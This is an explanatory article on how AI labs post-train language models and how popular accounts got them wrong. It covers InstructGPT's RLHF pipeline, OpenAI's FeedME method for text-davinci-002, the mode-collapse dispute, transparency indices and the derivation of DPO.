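# Common Beliefs About How AI Labs Post-Train Their Models, and How They Go Wrong

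## Post-training methods and how outsiders learn about them

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a language model behaves and reasons. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since its training text contains both patterns. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers, or into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering.

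AI companies publish only part of what they do in post-training, and some publish very little. Tutorials, blogs, courses and forum posts fill the gap, and a few of their accounts are now widely taken as fact. A "folk narrative" here means a widely repeated account of lab practice that goes further than its sources support. Five have persisted: that OpenAI trained its 2022 model text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); that a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then replaced RLHF; that Anthropic replaced human judges with AI ones; that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 relied on a tree search over reasoning steps and on a model that graded each step; and that GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, later replaced RLHF.

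The test for each account is to compare what people claimed with the original source and find what was left out. The omission can be small, such as the name of a model, a date, or the difference between a research experiment and a product.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

Public explanations of post-training usually start from an OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. People wrote example responses for the model to imitate and ranked the model's own responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tuned the model towards responses that people would rank highly.

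Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen example responses. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a small, hand-picked set of good answers. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and had them write the responses they would want to see. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers trying earlier versions of the model. Judged by prediction error on held-out examples, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, but the team trained them for 16 passes because the extra training improved human ratings.

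The rankings went into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

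Here x is the prompt, y_w the response the contractor preferred, y_l the other response, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Under this formula, two responses with equal scores should each be preferred half the time, and a response with a one-point lead should be preferred about 73% of the time. Only score differences affect the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

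To see how far such scores generalise, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model of this kind matches people's preferences only moderately well, about as often as people agree with each other.

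The reinforcement learning used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm from 2017. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to one of about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and those that score below it less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO is an online method, meaning that the model learns from responses it generates during training, whereas an offline method learns from a fixed dataset. The team could also collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model, though most of its comparisons came from the SFT models.

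The setup is resource-intensive because it involves four networks at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model and the value function. A lot of later research tries to remove one of them. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, and GRPO doesn't use a value function.

The InstructGPT paper became the reference point because of its results. Contractors preferred output from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to output from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A good prompt improved GPT-3's output, SFT improved it more, and PPO improved it further.

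Rejection sampling is a less resource-intensive way to use a score. The developer has the model generate several responses to a prompt, keeps the best-scored ones, and fine-tunes the model on them. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, one of a set of disclosure records from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes how DeepSeek used the method in building R1, its 2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek sampled responses from a model partway through reinforcement learning, kept a selection, and used them as SFT data for a fresh round of training. Rejection sampling is hard to classify, since some readers will call it SFT because the training step is plain imitation, while others will call it RLHF if human preferences decided which responses were kept.

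### The RLHF objective

The reinforcement learning step has a compact statement, which papers and textbooks usually give in this form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the expected reward, the average score that the reward model gives to the responses y that the policy π generates for prompts x. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model π_ref. For InstructGPT, the reference was the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalizes drift.

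Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a response. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the penalty subtracts about 0.23 points from that response's reward. The shift is worthwhile only if the response scores about that much higher than one whose probability has not changed. If β is zero, only the score matters, and if β is very large, the model stays where SFT left it.

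Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, mostly between outputs of SFT models, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that sort of text. Without the penalty, optimisation tends to produce responses that score well but read badly.

InstructGPT's full objective had a third term, which most later presentations leave out. PPO training had made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called such declines an "alignment tax" and reduced them by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, weighted by a coefficient γ. When Ouyang and colleagues write "InstructGPT" without qualification, they mean this version. The textbook formula therefore simplifies what OpenAI trained.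 This simplification is harmless, but more harmful ones also arise when later accounts leave out details.

### Two meanings of "RLHF"

RLHF in the narrow sense, which Ouyang and colleagues use, is reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human comparisons. The term is also used loosely for any tuning on human preferences. The loose sense also appears in formal documents. Stanford CRFM gives companies a sample answer to follow when they describe their training stages. The sample, as printed in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, lists "RLHF" as a stage that aligns outputs with "human preference judgments" and mentions neither a reward model nor an algorithm.

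| Method | Where the training signal comes from | Narrow RLHF? | Loose RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written examples | Human demonstrations | No | No |
| PPO, as in InstructGPT | Reward model built from human comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Rejection sampling on human preferences | People, or a reward model built from their comparisons, pick the responses | No | Yes |
| DPO on human comparisons | The comparisons themselves | No | Yes |
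| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI model's preferences | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | A correct answer or a passed test | No | No |

The claim that DPO replaced RLHF makes sense only if "RLHF" is used in the narrow sense. In the loose sense, a lab that moves from PPO to DPO is still doing RLHF. Because the term is ambiguous, a company that writes "we used RLHF" may mean any of the three methods with a "yes" in the last column. Neither sense requires PPO. A lab could replace PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm, keep the human comparisons and the reward model, and still be doing RLHF even in the narrow sense.

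### What each kind of evidence can establish

Outsiders learn about post-training from documents and remarks that vary widely in quality. The best sources are technical reports that name the algorithm, such as DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1. DeepSeek described four stages for R1: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more SFT on data that included rejection-sampled responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Stanford CRFM gave R1 credit for disclosing its training stages and the purpose of each.

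Even a report of that quality shows only how the model it covers was trained. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it trained earlier models, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* withheld the point for Claude 4 because its scorers found it unclear whether those descriptions still applied. A claim about how Anthropic trains Claude today is uncertain for the same reason if it rests on an old paper.

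The next source is the model card or system card, a developer's summary of a model's training, tests and risks. A card typically names a family of methods. In the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", a chain of thought being the model's written reasoning. This shows that OpenAI did not rely on imitation alone, but not which algorithm it used, where the reward came from, or whether anything graded the individual steps of reasoning. Stanford CRFM asks companies to list every training stage. For o3, OpenAI answered with a line about having increased the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold, and CRFM gave it no credit. A year later, the card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* is no more specific, and its account of reasoning training again refers to reinforcement learning in general.

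Lab employees can reveal details in talks, podcasts and posts that the labs' documents leave out. Their statements carry the most weight when the speaker worked on the model and names it. But people use terms loosely, especially "RLHF", and an employee may be thinking of a research project or last year's model. Such a statement can show that a lab used a method somewhere, but it seldom gives the whole recipe for a product. Still, one precise sentence from someone who built the model can be more informative than a vague model card, so this ordering of sources is only a default.

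A leaked document is weak evidence because outsiders usually cannot check who wrote it, when it was written, or whether the plan it describes was ever used in a product. It can raise questions worth investigating, but it is not enough to support a claim until a better source confirms it.

Lastly, people try to infer how a model was trained from how it writes. The InstructGPT results show why this is hard. The SFT and PPO models both followed instructions, and the difference between them was how often contractors preferred one over the other across many prompts. A handful of chat replies would not reveal that difference, and the choice between two reinforcement learning algorithms would be even harder to detect. A model's behaviour can show that it has had some post-training, and can sometimes be evidence against a specific claim about the method, but it cannot distinguish between methods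 that would produce similar text.

A method's absence from a company's documents does not show that the company did without it, because companies leave things out for reasons unrelated to use. Only a statement from the developer that it did not use the method can settle the question. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that each training stage has numerous objectives "that we do not exhaustively list out". Google has cited trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering as reasons for withholding details of compute and architecture. Some omissions are temporary, and DeepSeek later published the hours of computing that went into R1's post-training in its paper in *Nature*. An omission is stronger evidence of non-use in a report that claims to list every stage, since an unlisted stage would make that report wrong. In a system card that contains only a few general sentences, an omission is almost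 no evidence.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much companies disclose. The third edition of a study that began in 2023, it scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies supplied their own answers, and the researchers compiled answers for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and every company then had a chance to respond.

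The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and not far above the 37 of the first edition. Only about half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, the two indicators most directly related to post-training methods, and this was also a decline. Companies were somewhat more willing to disclose the aims of post-training than its methods. Seven of the 13 listed the capabilities they had optimised for, and eight listed the safety measures they had applied. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train the model. It also disclosed that post-training and related experiments accounted for $2 million of the roughly $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model.

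Part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the indicators and in the companies assessed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged between the two editions. They wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but the new rules required it to list those it had specifically optimised for in post-training. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average about 22 points, while the nine companies in both editions average about 49.

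Seven of those nine companies scored lower than the year before, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously given. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford CRFM's site still presents the December 2025 edition as the current one.

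Meta is the clearest case of decline. It released two Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, but it published no technical report. Its Index score fell from 60 to 31, with losses on both training stages and training objectives. Outsiders have a model card, which Meta cites in its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) has a title similar to that of Meta's own Llama 3 report, but it compiles facts that were already public and does not replace the missing technical report. Google did publish a model card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers took up the matter, according to the Index team's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

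Developers that release open weights are not always open about training. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points, against 35 for the eight closed ones, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. Without IBM, the open group's lead shrinks to about four points. Meta is also no longer a dependable member of that group. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company turned away from open weights with its Muse Spark model.

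The total score is also a poor guide to how much a company reveals about post-training. Anthropic scored 46 overall, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32, but DeepSeek earned both points on training stages and objectives, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned neither. An outsider who wants to know how labs do reinforcement learning will therefore find far more to read about R1 than about o3 or Claude 4, and may assume that the other labs work the same way.

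New laws have so far done little to make developers disclose how they post-train their models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. Wan and colleagues expect the Act to improve disclosure about data. They also point out that it requires developers to publish little else, and the accompanying code of practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing the rest of their documentation. California's law, like the EU's, requires transparency about the risks of frontier models. A developer can publish a complete data summary and a complete account of risks without naming its post-training algorithm.

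## The belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-002 through its API. The model followed instructions far more readily than the original GPT-3, and some researchers studied it to learn how human feedback changes a language model. Many of them believed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, but OpenAI had actually used a kind of supervised fine-tuning. The mistake is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI later published the method and someone who had repeated the claim explained in writing how it happened.

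### A side note in January 2022

The confusion began with the name "InstructGPT", which Ouyang and colleagues used for the models they had trained with PPO and OpenAI also used for the models in its API. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models were now the API's default, called RLHF the "core technique" behind them, and described the steps from human demonstrations to PPO. Readers naturally took the API models to be the PPO models from Ouyang and colleagues' paper.

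The qualification was in the second of five side notes at the foot of the page, where OpenAI wrote that the deployed models were "updated versions trained using the same human feedback data". OpenAI had trained them with "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

Even someone who found the note could not have told from it that OpenAI had left out reinforcement learning altogether, because "slightly different" could also describe PPO with a few altered settings. The note also predates text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released between March and June 2022 (accounts differ), so a reader would have had to guess whether it applied to the new model.

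### The mode-collapse post

On 8 November 2022, a researcher who writes as Janus published a long post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The date comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a copy of the post on the website of Conjecture, the company where Janus did the work. The original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation, where it describes a generator that keeps producing the same few pictures. Janus used it for a language model's drastic bias towards particular completions.

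*Mysteries of mode collapse* mostly reports observations. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. Replies from davinci, the original GPT-3 without post-training, varied widely. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

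Janus also tested whether the model was just behaving as if it had a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. If so, turning the temperature up should have restored the variety. But at 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense. In another test, Janus overwrote part of a reply and let the model continue. The model usually worked the change into the reply and then drifted back to the same ending, once word for word.

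RLHF looked like a good explanation for all this. Pretraining penalises a model for being more confident than the text warrants, so a pretrained model should spread its probability over every plausible continuation. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, which can make it drop the alternatives. Janus could also cite models that OpenAI had in fact optimised against a reward model. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had described one that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up steering every story towards a wedding party. The reasoning was sound enough, but it depended on text-davinci-002 having been trained with RLHF, which nobody had checked.

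### The correction

By 19 November Janus had heard from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. Janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title, put a correction at the top, and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would see it.

In the correction, Janus could not remember how the claim had become an unquestioned assumption, but suspected it was because people who seemed likely to know had not contradicted it. Janus had talked for months with dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and in the post had thanked researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions. Janus had also been more confident because RLHF would have explained the model's behaviour so neatly. Janus discovered OpenAI's side note only while writing the correction. Others had made the same assumption on Twitter and in other posts,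 and Janus apologised for helping to perpetuate a "misinformation cascade".

Janus left the body of the post unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF" in references to the model's training. This was honest, but anyone who starts reading partway through, or quotes from the post, still picks up the old claim.

### How FeedME works

OpenAI named the method in its "Model index for researchers", a documentation page that listed API models and how the company had trained them. OpenAI has since taken the page down, but an appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003. The first lists the training method as "FeedME", described as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7/7 for overall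 quality. The second lists PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons. FeedME is short for "feedback made easy", an expansion that also appears in *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on an alternative to RLHF.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Existing models write responses to a set of prompts.
2. Labelers give each response a score for overall quality, with 7 as the top mark.
3. OpenAI keeps the responses that scored 7, discards the rest, and adds demonstrations that people wrote from scratch.
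4. A model trains on the combined set by ordinary next-token prediction.

The last step minimises the standard SFT loss, which is −log π(y|x) summed over every prompt x and response y in the set, where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Human judgement affects this step only through the choice of examples in the set.

PPO uses human judgement differently. If the value function expects a score of 2 for some prompt, a response that scores 2.6 becomes more likely and one that scores 1.5 becomes less likely. In effect, each response has a weight that can be large or small, positive or negative. In FeedME the weight is either one or zero. A response rated 6 out of 7 has no effect on the model, and neither does one rated 1, so the model never learns directly that a response was bad.

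PPO is also online, meaning the model trains on responses it generates during training, whereas FeedME, as OpenAI described it, is offline and trains the model to imitate a fixed set of responses that other models and people wrote. FeedME probably also lacked the KL penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used with PPO, since ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't include one.

FeedME closely resembles rejection sampling and is just as hard to classify. LessWrong users argued over whether it counts as reinforcement learning. One held that it does if a developer repeatedly has a model generate responses and trains it on the best-rated ones. This view has a mathematical basis, since a simple reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of one for a top mark and zero otherwise would make the same update, provided that the responses came from the current model. In FeedME they came from other models,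 so the equivalence is only approximate. By the definitions used here, text-davinci-002 had RLHF only in the loose sense of tuning on human preferences. The people who claimed in 2022 that it was trained with RLHF meant the narrow sense, because they were pointing to the InstructGPT paper.

### Whether RLHF was still partly responsible

The index does not identify the models that wrote the 7/7 samples. A LessWrong user asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's January announcement. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, he answered that the samples came from several models OpenAI had trained earlier, and that base models had probably contributed few or none. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. Some may have been PPO models from the InstructGPT project. If so, and if they already had the stock phrases and favourite numbers, text-davinci-002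 could have picked up these habits by imitation. RLHF would then have caused the behaviour even though OpenAI never applied it to this model. But the earlier models could equally have come from plain SFT or previous rounds of FeedME.

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture compared the base model davinci, text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. They reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* that the fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. On some other prompts davinci was the most predictable of the three, and they found no consistent ranking. They also revisited Janus's example of a comic story about a lawyer for Google's chatbot LaMDA, in which the narrator kept walking out. Davinci produced the same ending in six of ten attempts. That run used a temperature of 0.3, which itself reduces variety, so the result shows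 only that a pretrained model can easily produce that ending.

The Conjecture team argued that these results count against the copying theory, because samples from PPO models could hardly have passed on a collapse that those models don't show. The KL penalty is one reason PPO might narrow a model less than plain fine-tuning does. The team's evidence is suggestive at best, since text-davinci-003 came later and isn't the model that produced the samples.

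A commenter who had used both models extensively also disagreed with the broader conclusion. In their experience, text-davinci-003 was harder to redirect and would keep writing cheerful rhymed verse when asked for something else, while text-davinci-002 switched topic and form easily. The Conjecture test could miss this difference because it measured how predictable the next token was. A model can word each line in many ways and still write the same poem every time, just as Christiano's model could reach its wedding by many routes. The Conjecture team accepted that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and added that GPT-4's technical report, published after they wrote the post, showed that RLHF made that model's probabilities less reliable.

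Some of the differences that Janus saw in the original comparison could also have come from pretraining, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, code-davinci-002, rather than on davinci. Janus suspected as much in a footnote, and found that the two base models picked random numbers in much the same way.

A proper test of whether text-davinci-002 inherited its habits from an RLHF model would require training several models on known data with different methods, or at least examining the samples that OpenAI used. Outsiders can no longer even repeat the original observations, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 would leave the API on 4 January 2024. The question remains open, and probably only OpenAI could answer it.

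### The dispute over whether OpenAI misled its readers

The episode came up again on LessWrong in February 2025, when a user accused OpenAI of lying about its research by letting people believe for ten months of 2022 that the API models were the models in its paper. Another user replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that it was easy to get the wrong idea without reading the documentation very carefully. This user added that the company had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had. The first user then asked for a single example of someone who had understood the announcement correctly before the index came out.

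The length of that period depends on when OpenAI published the index, and the forum accounts differ. The accuser gave October 2022. A commenter under Janus's 19 November update wrote that OpenAI had "just released" the index, and Janus believed on that date that the January side note was all OpenAI had published on the subject. The same comment includes the training method of text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, so the version that people cite more likely dates from late November. An earlier version without text-davinci-003 could have appeared in October, which would reconcile the accounts.

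The evidence is too weak to say that OpenAI lied. The side note was true, and a company trying to hide the difference had no need to mention it. But the announcement was misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be. OpenAI used the InstructGPT name and described RLHF in the main text, and mentioned the exception only vaguely in the side note. Saying that readers missed the note is a weak defence, because it didn't contain the fact they needed. The promised publication would have solved the problem, but outsiders eventually got only a line in a list of models.

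People also disagreed about whether OpenAI should have shared the details. One participant in the discussion of Conjecture's test thought the secrecy might do more good than harm, but found it "frustrating how much energy has been sunk into speculation". Another thought the company should have been open from the start.

### What depended on the label

The conclusion that depended most on this error was that RLHF causes mode collapse, and people kept believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. By March 2023, according to Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, the connection had "stuck", and several later posts took it for granted. It may still be true of other models, but text-davinci-002 is not a direct example of it.

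Academic authors could avoid this mistake by describing the training more broadly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared the opinions in models' answers with those of the American public, described OpenAI's instruction-following models as tuned on human feedback by "supervised or reinforcement learning". Its findings concern human feedback in general, so they don't change if text-davinci-002 turns out to be an SFT model.

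In a footnote to *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) wrote of the API models: "The precise method is unpublished and differs from the original instructGPT". This is not clearly the example that the accuser asked for. The paper first appeared in October 2022, but the version with the footnote also covers GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and by then the index was public.

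The same paper shows how much mislabeling a model's training method could distort conclusions about what improved it. Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand indirect answers, such as "I have to work" in reply to a party invitation. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was right 57.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Text-davinci-001, which OpenAI trained with FeedME as it did text-davinci-002, scored 72.3%. With five examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 reached 79.6% and text-davinci-003 reached 79.7%, against an average of 86.2% for people. So the large improvement on this task came with supervised fine-tuning, and the move to PPO in text-davinci-003 added nothing measurable. Someone who believed that all three were RLHF models would have credited the improvement to reinforcement learning. Ruis and colleagues avoided this mistake by grouping the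 models by the kind of instructions in their training data.

The belief also affects how people interpret comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Scale, a company that supplied human feedback to OpenAI, introduced text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor, and compared the two. When sorting 250 Yelp reviews by sentiment with four examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, with 91.6% accuracy against 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model was ahead by more than 30%. It also wrote summaries about 65% longer and could produce rhymes, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do. Someone who thinks both were RLHF models would see these as differences between two versions of the same method, but once the labels are corrected, they look like effects of adding reinforcement learning. Even that interpretation is uncertain, because OpenAI's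 documentation warned that it may have trained different models on different data, and the index does not show what fine-tuning text-davinci-003 had before PPO.

Other researchers also used FeedME as a baseline. The *SuperHF* team fine-tuned an open model on the preferred response from each of 49,516 human comparisons and called the result FeedME. This filter is looser than OpenAI's, which required a 7/7 rating, because the better of two responses may still be poor. Almost a year after the index appeared, the team also credited FeedME, a method from OpenAI's API, to Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT paper instead describes SFT, a reward model and PPO.

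### Fu's genealogy of GPT-3.5

After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, many people wanted to know where its abilities came from. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an answer on 11 December, three days after they started writing it. *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* presents a family tree of OpenAI's models, based on the model index. They hoped it would make language models more transparent and help others reproduce GPT-3.5. In their account, code-davinci-002 was the common ancestor, supervised instruction tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, and RLHF produced text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

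Their argument depended on text-davinci-002 having been trained with supervised tuning rather than RLHF, because they were trying to match each ability to a stage of training. They concluded that supervised tuning had made the model better at following instructions without examples but worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Text-davinci-003 had regained some of that ability, probably, they thought, because OpenAI had mixed ordinary language modelling into its training, as in the InstructGPT paper.

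Anyone who learned the family tree therefore also learned the right label, even if they didn't know there had been a mistake. Fu and colleagues also published a Chinese version, and the text reappeared on other sites. One copy, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源*, has the supervised label and refers readers to OpenAI's index. Yang taught at the University of Chicago from slides titled *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, which were "mostly based on Yao Fu's blog". A student's summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, copies the table of models and methods.

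That table also simplifies by matching text-davinci-002 to the supervised part of the InstructGPT paper, where the model learned only from demonstrations that people had written. It omits the 7/7 samples from earlier models, which were the only route by which RLHF could have shaped text-davinci-002.

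## How the claim that DPO replaced RLHF arose and spread

The claim that direct preference optimization (DPO) "replaced RLHF" came from how other people summarised published work. A group at Stanford University had described DPO in full in May 2023, with the derivation, the loss and the test results. People were wrong about text-davinci-002, by contrast, because OpenAI had not published how it trained the model. The Stanford group showed that DPO pursues the same mathematical goal as RLHF by a simpler route. "Replaced" can mean this, but it can also mean that AI companies stopped using reinforcement learning, which the group never claimed.

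### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from a reference model. For any reward r, there is a known formula for the policy that does best on this objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The factor grows faster when β is smaller. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because that would mean scoring every response the model could write, so researchers had used PPO to approach the best policy step by step.

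Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the best policy fixes the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Because a reward model's predictions depend only on score differences, the constant cancels. The group could therefore write the reward in terms of the policy and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is:

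−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the loss OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, except that β times a log-ratio replaces each score. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this substitution.

Suppose β is 0.1, and that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred response, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The logistic function converts that margin into a 57% chance that the preferred response is chosen over the rejected one, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69.

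Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and is weighted by how badly the model ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in this example, and it approaches zero as the margin in favor of the preferred response grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the preferred response has become less likely than it was before training. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course, Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), describes a DPO run in which the margin kept widening while the probability of the preferred responses drifted down. The lost probability has to go to other responses,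 including ones that nobody compared.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

PPO keeps four models in memory, and DPO drops two of them, the reward model and the value function. The policy also doesn't generate responses during training, and the core of the loss takes four lines of code. A developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half.

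DPO keeps RLHF's preference data and objective. Someone or something still has to decide which of two responses is better, and β still controls how far the model may move from the reference. In its basic form, DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs. If the model starts to make a new kind of mistake during training, those pairs may contain nothing that would correct it.

### Three claims in one slogan

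"DPO replaced RLHF" can mean that DPO replaced PPO in open models, that it replaced reinforcement learning at the leading labs, or that it made preference feedback unnecessary. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often support one with evidence for another.

The claim about open models is the closest to the truth. From late 2023, groups outside the big labs usually used DPO to train on preferences. But few of them had been using PPO, so for most, DPO was their first working method of preference training rather than a replacement. Lambert recalls that when DPO came out, many were still struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most "aligned" open models had only had SFT.

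The claim that leading labs have replaced RLHF with DPO needs evidence from the labs themselves. A university experiment can show that a lab might benefit from switching, but not that it has switched.

The claim that DPO made feedback unnecessary is wrong, because the loss requires a preferred and a rejected response. The mistake is easy to make because "no reward model" sounds like "no reward", and the developers of the first famous DPO model advertised that it had needed no human annotation.

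### Small experiments and two influential models

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given drift from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, DPO had the best trade-off, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

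In another experiment, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

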